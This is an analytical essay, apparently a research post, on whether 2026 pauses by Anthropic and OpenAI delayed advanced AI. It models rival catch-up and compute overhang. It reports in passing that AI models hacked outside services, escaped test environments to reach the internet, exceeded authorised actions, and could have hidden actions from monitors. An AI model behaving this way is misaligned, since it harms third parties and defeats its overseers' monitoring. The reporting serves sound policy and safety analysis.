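A leader can also speed up rivals by putting pressure on them. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", although he thinks leadership lets Anthropic pull the rest of the industry towards safer practices. If a pause removes some of this pressure, s in the formula increases. How much pressure it removes depends on whether rivals use the pause to slow down or to overtake.

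Rivals could gain customers from a company that stops. Tech Trenches quotes a warning in Anthropic's stock-market filing that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. Companies list every plausible danger in the risk section of such a filing, so the warning is not a forecast. Customers have little reason to leave during a short delay if the company's products are still on sale and improving. Some would leave during a long delay, but their money would help a rival only after the rival had used it to buy chips and hire staff.

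Engineers who want to train the largest models may leave a company that has stopped training them. But a pause could also attract staff. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice. If a pause attracted more good researchers than it drove away, c could be negative, and the pause would delay the timeline by more than expected from the lead alone.

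Whether rivals get the company's chips depends on what it does with them. If it keeps them for safety research or serving customers, rivals get none. If it cancels orders, the manufacturer can sell those chips to the next company in line. A pause of a few weeks is unlikely to lead to cancelled orders, so c is probably small for short pauses. Over several years c could grow large, in which case a long pause gains less than the formula predicts with a fixed c.

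### Why a late product may not mean late transformative AI

Releasing a product three months earlier or later does not move the arrival of transformative AI by three months. Release dates are therefore an unreliable measure of leads and delays, though people often use them because they are public.

If OpenAI had released ChatGPT three months later, its researchers would have kept working in the meantime. The companies already active in the field had enough money to move at nearly full speed until GPT-4 came out. GPT-4 would have been just as capable and earned just as much. Governments would also have started paying attention later, which could have cancelled some of the benefit of the delay for anyone who hoped that regulation would slow AI down.

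A counterargument is that ChatGPT's release drew more money and talent into AI than an ordinary product would have, and investment that arrives earlier has longer to compound. How much this matters depends on what investors respond to. If they respond mainly to excitement, a later ChatGPT would have meant later investment, but if they respond to what models can do and earn, the release of GPT-4 would have brought in most of the money anyway. Both excitement and revenue attract capital, so a later ChatGPT would probably have delayed some of the investment but not all of it.

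The three months does not seem to be a minimum, though some people treat it as one because everything after the product also happens earlier. If every later step had happened exactly three months sooner, transformative AI would have come only three months sooner. For a bigger effect, the early release would also have to shorten the gaps between later steps, and someone would have to show that those gaps would not have closed anyway.

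The same reasoning applies to a company that holds a model back. When Anthropic kept Mythos from general release for four months, rivals had four months to catch up commercially. But a company that delays a release can still use the model internally, including for research on its successor. So d in the formula should count the time lost in developing more capable AI. A late release adds to d only to the extent that lost revenue, lost user feedback or lower investment slows that development.

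### When the leader's own models do the research

So far, three-month leads have stayed the same length because the leader and its rivals have progressed at the same speed. Recursive self-improvement could change that, because whoever has the best models may pull further ahead.

Suppose that the leader needs 24 more months of work at the old speed to reach some level of capability, and its nearest rival needs 27. The lead that the leader has when it arrives depends on how much each of them speeds up (the figures are invented):

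| Leader's speed | Rival's speed | Leader arrives after | Rival arrives after | Lead on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1× | 24 months | 27 months | 3 months |
| 2× | 2× | 12 months | 13.5 months | 1.5 months |
| 2× | 1.5× | 12 months | 18 months | 6 months |
| 2× | 1× | 12 months | 27 months | 15 months |

In the formula, L is the leader's lead when advanced AI arrives. If every company doubles its speed, that lead shrinks to six weeks, and with s and c at zero, a six-month pause by the leader delays advanced AI by only six weeks. If only the leader doubles its speed, no rival can take its place in time, so the same pause delays advanced AI by the full six months, and the leader's restraint matters far more than anything its followers do.

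METR has produced the best outside evidence on how fast Anthropic is improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside the company between 12 August and 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

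The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from the research group Epoch AI that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

In a passage quoted by thezvi, METR judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. It attributed most of it, perhaps 80% according to Bot Mutiny, to Anthropic's use of AI in research, but with a lot of uncertainty. If the doubling and the 80% are both right, Anthropic would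 have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the earlier rate without the additional help from AI.

Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model gave a much higher figure, reporting in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. An engineer who writes code in a tenth of the time may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

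The doubling itself is open to doubt. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate real improvement, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it did the analysis. Because of the redactions, readers also have to trust METR's judgement more than they should. In the estimate's favour, it included unreleased models, which public figures leave out. An earlier estimate of 1.7, in the technical document for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, did not include the newest unreleased models. There is good evidence of some acceleration, but much weaker evidence that it was twofold.

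The evidence is weaker still on whether Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals. METR's estimate covered only Anthropic, and the speedup fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic may have accelerated more than the others, but METR said that Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. OpenAI is also trying to automate its research and aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028. A few weeks after METR's report, Amodei still described the American companies as rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that none had pulled far ahead by then.

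That could change quickly. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the following 12 months, but it was not confident of this because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

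According to thezvi, METR's own team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If they misjudged one company's speed by that much, outside estimates of the gap between two companies deserve little confidence. A similar study of OpenAI or Google, with the same access to unreleased models, would help show whether the leader is pulling away or all the companies are speeding up together.

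## What happened when companies paused in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI stopped or postponed parts of their work at least six times in 2026, while rivals kept releasing models. These pauses are the closest thing so far to a test of a partial slowdown. Most lasted weeks rather than months, and neither company stopped all its research.

| Company and dates | What stopped | What continued | Length | A rival's release around then |
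|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to June | General release of Mythos | Training, as far as outsiders know | About four months | Meta's Muse Spark, 8 April |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cyber evaluations and some riskier training environments | Training in other environments | Several weeks | xAI's Grok 4.6, 12 August |
| OpenAI, before 18 August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release; the largest planned run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | Grok 4.6 |
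| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Security tests with AI agents | 11 days | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September |
| OpenAI, October | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Frontier training, from 1 October | No announced end | Google's first Gemini 4 models, from mid-October |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of the next model | Smaller-scale research and some releases | At least six weeks | Google's Gemini 4 Neon, 18 November |

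### OpenAI stops after two escapes

OpenAI paused in August after the attack on Hugging Face. Its models had also hacked four other services, which the company did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then went through the remaining work case by case.

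OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes after pretraining, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a high score. By then OpenAI had a second reason for caution: early evidence suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability.

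When OpenAI announced this on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many experiments with Astra were waiting to move to more secure systems. Safety and alignment work moved to those systems first. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*, and launched GPT-6 Astra within a week. The August post gives no start or end date for the two weeks, so it is unclear whether xAI's Grok 4.6, which 9to5Mac reported on 12 August, came out during them.

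In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused again. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause therefore began around 20 September, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days later.

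OpenAI used the 11-day pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its own research systems. The agents escaped from their isolated test environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. The pause led to repairs that remain useful whether or not it delayed advanced AI.

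During the September pause, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI had presumably done most of the training by then. Shelving the model kept it from customers, but OpenAI could still use whatever its researchers had learned from building it to develop the next model.

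### Anthropic holds back a model, then a training run

Anthropic's longest delay was in releasing a model. It withheld Mythos from the general public from February to June and, by Amodei's account, probably lost a good part of its lead. In April the company called the model too dangerous for the public, and according to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group got access to it the same day. Christiano's worry that a powerful model might leak while its developer holds it back was therefore plausible. Meta also launched its Muse Spark model in April, Axios reported.

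Anthropic said in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier, according to the Anadolu Agency, it had disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

In its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, Anthropic disclosed that it had put off pretraining its next frontier model for more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against theft of model weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). (The weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who copies them has the model.) The delay became widely known on 30 November. In his essay, Amodei said that it would last at least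 six weeks, from November to January, and added better alignment as a reason. He said that no incident had prompted it and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

Anthropic described how it was using the time. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the engineers it moved to safety work came mainly from its pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams, and that the next group to move includes some senior technical leaders. Anthropic also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Before it adopts a major new training method, it now checks whether the method is safe and whether people can still monitor the resulting models.

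Some of this work could also make the next model more capable. Anthropic is improving its pretraining data and reinforcement learning environments to improve alignment, and cleaner data and better practice tasks tend to help with everything else too. Security repairs, by contrast, take time from capable engineers and probably add nothing to a model's abilities.

The essay also announced that Anthropic would hold off on general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. This hold cannot have covered the whole training delay, because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a reposted news item. Google claims the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents.

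### Stopping one activity leaves the others running

Building a frontier model involves several kinds of work, and a company can stop one without stopping the rest. Researchers test new methods in small experiments, then use the ones that worked in a large pretraining run. They improve the resulting model with reinforcement learning. The company then uses the model in products and, increasingly, in the next round of research.

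Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's smaller experiments would make up for some but by no means all of the delay. Methods that researchers discover in November and December will be ready when the run starts in January. If better methods kept cutting costs about fourfold a year, as Amodei estimated in 2025, a run that started six weeks late would perform about as well as one that started on time with 17% more compute. The true figure is probably lower, because Anthropic moved capability researchers to other work.

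OpenAI's August pause, by contrast, stopped reinforcement learning on models close to release, where a two-week delay can postpone a product by two weeks. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and nothing in OpenAI's August post suggests that the company postponed pretraining.

The September pause was the shortest in the table but probably slowed research the most per day. It covered internal inference, which means running a model rather than training it, so OpenAI's researchers lost at least some uses of their best models for 11 days. If AI now does a large share of AI research, losing those uses slows almost everything, including experiments unrelated to the model that misbehaved. When Anthropic postponed a single run, its researchers kept all their tools.

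The length of a pause is therefore a poor measure of lost progress. Six weeks without a large pretraining run may set a company back less than two weeks without the models that write most of its code, and outsiders don't have the internal figures to compare the two.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no figures for these, and its statement covers the engineering work as well as the pause. OpenAI also said that monitoring models while they work takes about 20% as much compute as the models themselves use, though this varies a lot by type of work.

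This monitoring may slow OpenAI more than either of its pauses. Because monitoring adds 20% to the computing that the monitored work needs, a fixed number of chips can do about a sixth less of that work. That is a loss of roughly two months' work every year, while a two-week pause happens only once. The comparison is crude, since much of OpenAI's research doesn't need this monitoring and the company can buy more chips. But it suggests that a permanent safety requirement could slow a company more than a short pause.

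A pause also costs less when the company has another use for its chips. Siddiqui (2026) reported on 11 September, in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra was straining its capacity. A company that short of compute can use at least some of the chips from a paused training run to serve paying customers. It would also have a commercial reason to postpone training, which makes it harder to say how much of any slowdown came from caution.

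More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. This suggests that the warning in Anthropic's prospectus about slower progress and lost revenue describes a real risk. When a company earns its money from new models, customers will notice a long delay before the next one. Anthropic has also committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, nearly 13 years of revenue at the rate of early 2026, and owes that money whatever it does with them.

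Still, the harm from a six-week delay in pretraining would not show up for months, because the model was not going to be on sale in November anyway. Anthropic had newly released products to sell in the meantime.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic would not limit the pace of frontier development on its own, apart from letting in outside evaluators. He also accuses the company of playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Yet the prospectus disclosed a delay that Anthropic had adopted alone. Both can be true if the company saw the delay as time for security work that it had to finish anyway.

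Anthropic's shares rose despite the delay, gaining 15.9% on 30 November, the day of Amodei's essay, to close at $106.45, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The rise is weak evidence that markets reward restraint. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that track them had to buy the shares. Tech Trenches points this out and puts the rise that morning at only about 7%. Investors could also have read about the delay in the prospectus before the shares started trading.

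### Can outsiders check the dates?

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. It also objects that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough to go ahead. Outsiders likewise have only OpenAI's word that its September pause lasted 11 days, and the company announced the end of the pause more than three weeks after it happened.

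There are good reasons to believe Anthropic postponed something. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, as Tech Trenches concedes. The prospectus also came out before the training run's planned start in November, so the company did not invent the delay afterwards to explain a late model. More than a hundred people are changing jobs because of the new priorities, and many of them must know whether the run was due in November. Jacob Young, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, expected somebody to blow the whistle if the company were using the announcement as cover for racing ahead. Another commenter, Afterimage, thought that faking a pause now would throw away trust for a minor gain.

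A commenter called Archimedes raised a harder objection, asking whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. The three unreleased models that The Indian Express described would have given the company plenty to work on. In that case the delay could be real but set Anthropic back very little. Securities law and whistleblowers would not help much, because Anthropic would have told the truth.

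Someone with access to Anthropic's internal plans could settle the question by comparing the old schedule for its chips with how it actually used them in November and December. METR's researchers might have been able to do this, but their stay at the company ended on 29 October. Amodei writes that Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who are supposed to have the same access as employees. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz approves of this commitment, which OpenAI has matched, but doubts that the evaluators will see enough. He says that neither company is providing full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

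Outsiders have also had trouble checking OpenAI's repairs. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported in October that an earlier pilot review had found several weaknesses in the company's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes.

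A withheld release is somewhat easier to check, because anyone can see that a model is not on sale. But only the developer knows when it would otherwise have gone on sale, so outsiders cannot work out how long the delay was.

### Did any of this delay advanced AI?

Nobody can tell from these cases whether the pauses delayed advanced AI, and more careful record-keeping would only partly help. To measure a pause's effect, researchers would need to know when the company or its rivals would have reached the same capability without it. They can't observe, for example, how OpenAI would have progressed if it had kept training through August.

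The pauses are also too short to stand out from other changes. METR estimates that Anthropic is moving 1.5 to 2.8 times as fast as before, which means a year of work now produces about 18 to 34 months of progress at the old speed. If the true figure is 2 times, a complete stop of six weeks would lose three months of progress at the old speed, far less than the 16-month width of that range, and Anthropic did not stop completely.

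The effect of the pauses is hard to measure by comparing Google, which kept releasing models, with the rivals that paused. The Gemini 4 models released in October and November must have been in preparation for months, so their release dates reflect decisions Google made before Anthropic postponed anything. Google also has different chips, staff and sources of money. If it pulls ahead in 2027, the pauses or any of these other differences could explain it.

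OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work during the summer, and this overlap makes the effects of the pauses still harder to separate. RogerDearnaley, who also commented on StanislavKrym's post, thought OpenAI had lost about as much time to safety problems in the autumn as Anthropic's six weeks. OpenAI's two announced training pauses total only 25 days, although its largest run and its shelved model may have lost more time.

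When the two leading companies slow down at about the same time, they can delay advanced AI by more than either would have alone. Suppose Anthropic is a month ahead of OpenAI and three months ahead of Google. If only Anthropic loses six weeks, OpenAI reaches advanced AI first, and the delay is one month. If OpenAI loses six weeks too, Anthropic still gets there first, and the delay is the full six weeks. The extra two weeks result from both pauses together and can't be attributed to either one alone.

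These cases are also a poor guide to what longer slowdowns would be like. OpenAI stopped after its models had broken into other companies' systems or reached the internet without permission, and it had urgent repairs to make whatever its rivals were doing. Both its training pauses ended within weeks. Only Anthropic's last delay was, by the company's account, not prompted by an incident, and on 3 December it still had a month or more to run.

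## How much of a delay is lost to catching up

The first large training run after a pause can use all the chips, data centers and better methods that accumulated during it, so models may jump most of the way to where they would have been without the pause. Because of this overhang, even a worldwide pause, with no rivals still developing AI, can delay advanced AI by less than the length of the pause.

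Scott Alexander described the simplest form of the worry in his Astral Codex Ten review of the 2023 debate. A six-month halt to big training runs would not slow hardware progress, so once it ended, every company would rush to train on six months' worth of better chips. AI would then advance in one large jump instead of a series of small steps. A short pause could therefore make AI more dangerous, because developers would have less chance to find and fix faults in relatively simple systems first.

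### How big the jump could be

A simple formula estimates the delay that remains after the jump:

net delay = D × [1 − (h·gC + a·gA)/(gC + gA)]

D is the length of the pause, gC is the yearly growth of training compute, and gA is the yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency (how much less compute the same result needs). Both growth rates are natural logarithms, so they can be added even though compute and efficiency multiply each other. h is the share of the usual growth in compute that continues during the pause and is ready to use when the pause ends, and a is the same share for efficiency. The fraction in the formula is therefore the share of normal progress that accumulates during the pause. Like the formula for rivals, this one is an illustration that nobody has fitted to data.

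Suppose every developer stops large training runs for 12 months, at a time when training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold (natural logarithms of about 1.61 and 1.10). If chip makers and builders carry on as usual (h = 1) and half of the progress in methods continues (a = 0.5), about 80% of a normal year's progress accumulates during the pause ((1.61 + 0.55)/2.71), and advanced AI is delayed by only about 2.4 months. If the limit also covers chip production, so that only 30% of the growth in compute continues (h = 0.3), about 38% accumulates and the delay is about 7.4 months.

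A limit on training alone therefore gains about a third as much time as one that also covers chips. At these growth rates, compute accounts for roughly 60% of progress, and most of that becomes available as soon as a ban on training runs ends. Even a ban that stopped all work on methods while chips accumulated (h = 1, a = 0) would gain only 4.9 months. This supports Christiano's wish to include hardware in a global pause. It also supports the ten-year plan to make inference-only chips, since a stockpile of those would be nearly useless for training.

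### Are the growth rates right?

Two sources support the compute figure. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same rate for the most compute-intensive models.

Estimates of yearly efficiency gains vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the cost of running benchmarks and finds a gain of about threefold a year, the figure in the example. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of sixfold, with a range from no progress to fiftyfold. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds about 1.6-fold when the amount of data and model size stay fixed. At the high end is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually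 be 60× per Year*. It measures how quickly developers learn to match a capability that someone has already reached, which is easier than reaching it first.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. It acknowledges that this guess might change for trivial reasons.

Fortunately, the choice matters less than one would expect. The table gives the net delay from a 12-month pause, with compute growing fivefold and half of the progress in methods continuing:

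| Yearly growth in efficiency | Chips pile up (h = 1) | Limit also covers chips (h = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 1.4 months | 7.9 months |
| 3× | 2.4 months | 7.4 months |
| 6× | 3.2 months | 7.1 months |
| 10× | 3.5 months | 7.0 months |
| 60× | 4.3 months | 6.7 months |

Including chips helps in every row, but it helps less when methods improve quickly, and the field may be heading that way. If compute used to grow fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic would mean a 45-fold gain in efficiency every year, because compute was not growing any faster. But METR was unsure of the doubling and found a smaller speedup when it added other companies' models, so its estimate is only a reason to take the lower rows seriously.

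The share a is harder to estimate than the growth rate, and setting it at half is a guess. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to think that a depends on h. An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main inventions of that period and could account for less than a tenfold gain. They then compared the Transformer with its predecessor, the LSTM, at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. They extrapolate that, at the scale of 2023, 88% of the gains they could reconstruct came from the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and data.

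If most efficiency gains work like that, they occur only while compute grows. Suppose that 88% of the growth in efficiency follows compute, and half of the remainder continues during a pause. If chips keep piling up, a year without large training runs then delays AI by about nine days, because the first large run afterwards uses the stockpiled chips, and the extra compute brings the efficiency gains with it. If chip production is limited, the delay rises to more than eight months, so on this account its length depends almost entirely on whether the pause covers hardware.

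That is a large conclusion to draw from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. The Epoch AI piece objects that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, and suggests that much of the efficiency gain may come from better training data. It also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which fits that explanation better. If that is right, a would be well above half, because researchers can clean and generate data while no large run is under way. If a were 1, even a pause that limited chips would leave only five months of delay.

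### Belrose's case that a pause would backfire

Nora Belrose made the main case against pausing in the debate that Astral Codex Ten reviewed. In her essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, she argued that a pause would hold back alignment research, make a sudden leap in capability more likely, and push development underground or into countries with looser rules.

Her first two points both rest on the idea that researchers make AI safe by building a system, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. A pause leaves them without new systems to learn from, and the jump afterwards gives them a much more capable system with little time to correct it. Belrose thought that nearly all catastrophic risk from misaligned AI came from such sudden jumps.

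Belrose expected the leap because most proposals would stop training but leave chip research alone. Chips have so many other uses that stopping their development is politically much harder. If the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years, as it did from 2006 to 2021, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause. At the 49% annual growth Epoch AI now finds since 2023, it would buy about 54 times as much. Belrose added that better hardware improves even old models, because they can try more solutions and check their own work. The formula leaves this out, so the real delay may be shorter than its estimate.

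Her argument is strongest against a pause that ends all at once. She thought a gradual phase-out would help only partly, and she doubted that governments would manage one while countries outside the pause were catching up. But David Manheim, another participant, concluded that many opponents were attacking a kind of pause that supporters had not proposed. He wanted a pause that would last until a regulator was ready to examine each frontier model for signs of danger. With that regulator in place, a company that had stockpiled new chips could not simply use them all as soon as the pause ended.

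Zach Stein-Perlman argues more generally in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* that an overhang of unused capacity causes a jump only if the limit suddenly disappears or companies find a way around it. Instead of a ceiling on training compute that expires on a set date, he suggests one that rises gradually, or safety tests for each large run. He adds that some ways of slowing AI create no overhang, such as making compute more expensive or limiting the spread of ideas.

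Belrose's worry about alignment research applies less now than when she raised it. She feared that a pause would leave researchers with only GPT-4 to study, and she thought companies could already align it pretty well. She also thought the mostly theoretical work done before GPT-3 had achieved very little. A pause now would leave researchers with models that have broken into other companies' systems, and they could learn plenty from those. They still couldn't study any problems that appear only in stronger models.

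### A jump takes time and money

Stein-Perlman describes two extreme models of what happens when a developer resumes work after a pause. In one, progress follows an underlying curve and the developer quickly catches up with it. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate from where it stopped, so a one-year pause delays the developer by a full year. He thinks the truth is somewhere between them but doesn't know where. It helps to ask how good a model someone could have built in 2018 with as much compute as GPT-4 used. If that model would have been much worse than GPT-4, compute alone does not let a developer catch up.

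He expects developers to catch up only partly after a pause, mainly because they learn from each training run. A company training with ten times more compute than ever before will do it better if it learned from an intermediate run a year earlier. New models also bring in revenue, attract researchers and speed up research, and a pause interrupts all of this.

Money may limit the jump more than chips do. According to Epoch AI, training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, while the computing power a dollar buys rises 1.49-fold. The product of the two is close to the fivefold annual growth in training compute, so about three quarters of that growth comes from higher spending. If companies came out of a year's pause with the same training budgets as before, h would be about 0.25 even without restrictions on chips, and the pause would gain 7.8 months. To catch up fully, they would have to raise their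 budgets 3.5-fold at once, after a year without new frontier models to sell.

After a one-year pause, companies may well be able to catch up. Gigawatt data centers take about two years to build, so most of those due to open during the pause would already have been under construction when it began. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a lead time of one to three years for very large sites, and longer for some. Companies would also have committed much of the money in advance, as Anthropic already has. The argument that catching up takes time is more convincing for longer pauses, since few companies would order a data center in the third year of a ban without knowing when they could train in it.

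Chips would not lie idle during a pause. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes a shortage so severe that rental prices for four-year-old chips were rising. Other customers would presumably take whatever the training teams didn't need, and a company would later have to take the chips back from those paying customers. However, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points to a large amount of compute outside the leading companies. A developer could rent some of it for its first training run after a pause if it outbid the current users.

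Growth from longer training runs can't accumulate during a pause. A company can choose a longer run at any time, but then it has to wait longer for the model. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. If that third is lost and everything else continues, h is about 0.67, and a 12-month pause gains 4.8 months.

For a worldwide pause of about a year that doesn't restrict chip production, an h between 0.5 and 1 seems most plausible. If a is 0.5, the net delay is two and a half to six months, which is disappointing for a year without large training runs but well above zero.

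### Few other technologies have jumped

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reports a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress that found no good example of a technology catching up quickly after a pause. A good example would have shown steady growth, an interruption from outside and then a rapid return to the old trend, driven by improvements in some key input. If technologies usually caught up this way, history should contain many examples.

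The land speed record came closest to catching up. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, while aircraft makers developed the jet engine. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years before stalling again just short of the old trend. The delay after the war may also be a poor guide to delays in an important technology. If more money had depended on fast cars, someone might have put a jet engine in one much sooner.

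Progress in optical cables paused and then caught up quickly, but the pause came from the technology itself, because engineers had to make three changes at once before the next generation of cables would work. Prohibition is a better parallel to a policy, because the United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933 while industry in general kept improving. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* has no good figures for the cost of alcohol, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in price. The discussion under the study adds the US navy between the world wars as a possible case, though the other great powers' navies showed nothing similar.

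AI Impacts suggests several reasons why jumps are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. After scientists suspended experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, they replaced the ban with strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than they were before the suspension. Investors and students lose interest in a field that a government has just shut down. Companies that supply the field also lose a customer, which matters for AI because AI developers buy such a large share of advanced chips. AI Impacts expects AI progress to resume at its old rate or more slowly.

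These reasons apply mainly to long bans by governments. Companies that paused for a few weeks in 2026 kept their staff and investors, and chip makers had no reason to cut production. Because bans tend to last, Matthew Barnett feared that an AI pause would drag on indefinitely, and would then either collapse and release the whole overhang or need increasingly harsh international pressure to keep it going.

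The historical search is also a weaker test than one might expect from the number of graphs. In most technologies the key input improves by a few percent a year, so even a complete return to trend after a short interruption would be hard to see, whereas training compute has been growing by 400% a year. The AI boom shows how fast a new industry can use spare capacity. Before ChatGPT, as Second Thoughts points out, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and vast amounts of text were available in digital form. The world's supply of AI computing has since grown about a thousandfold. That growth took four years and didn't follow a ban, so it is not an example of a pause that backfired. The historical record is a good reason not to treat a jump as inevitable, but it is too weak to justify setting h close to zero.

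### Slowing now or slowing later

The formula applies to capabilities that developers would have reached after the pause was over. A capability that was due during the pause is delayed until the pause ends, however much has piled up by then. For a 12-month pause with the growth rates used above and a at half, leaving out the time the first new run takes, the delays are as follows:

| When the capability was due | Chips pile up (h = 1) | Limit also covers chips (h = 0.3) |
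|---|---|---|
| As the pause begins | 12 months | 12 months |
| 3 months into the pause | 9 months | 9 months |
| 6 months into the pause | 6 months | 7.4 months |
| At the end of the pause or later | 2.4 months | 7.4 months |

Anthropic's six-week delay, a small-scale example, will probably make its next model about six weeks late. But if the company's new chips keep arriving on time and 80% of its progress on methods continues, the formula gives a lasting delay of only three to four days for the models that follow. If progress resumes at its old rate with no catching up, those later models will all be six weeks late.

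A pause just before a dangerous capability arrives therefore delays it by much more than the same pause a year earlier. But if chips have piled up by the time the pause ends, developers get between nine and ten months of normal progress in one step, just when a sudden leap is most dangerous.

A month of delay may also be more valuable shortly before the critical models arrive than earlier on. In *Slowing AI*, Stein-Perlman writes that by then safety researchers have stronger models to work with and a clearer idea of what they need to make safe, and governments are paying attention. Developers can also spend the extra resources needed to make a particular model safe (the "alignment tax"), which they can't do before that model exists. He is unsure how much more valuable the time is, and he notes that the world may be changing so quickly by then that some things become harder.

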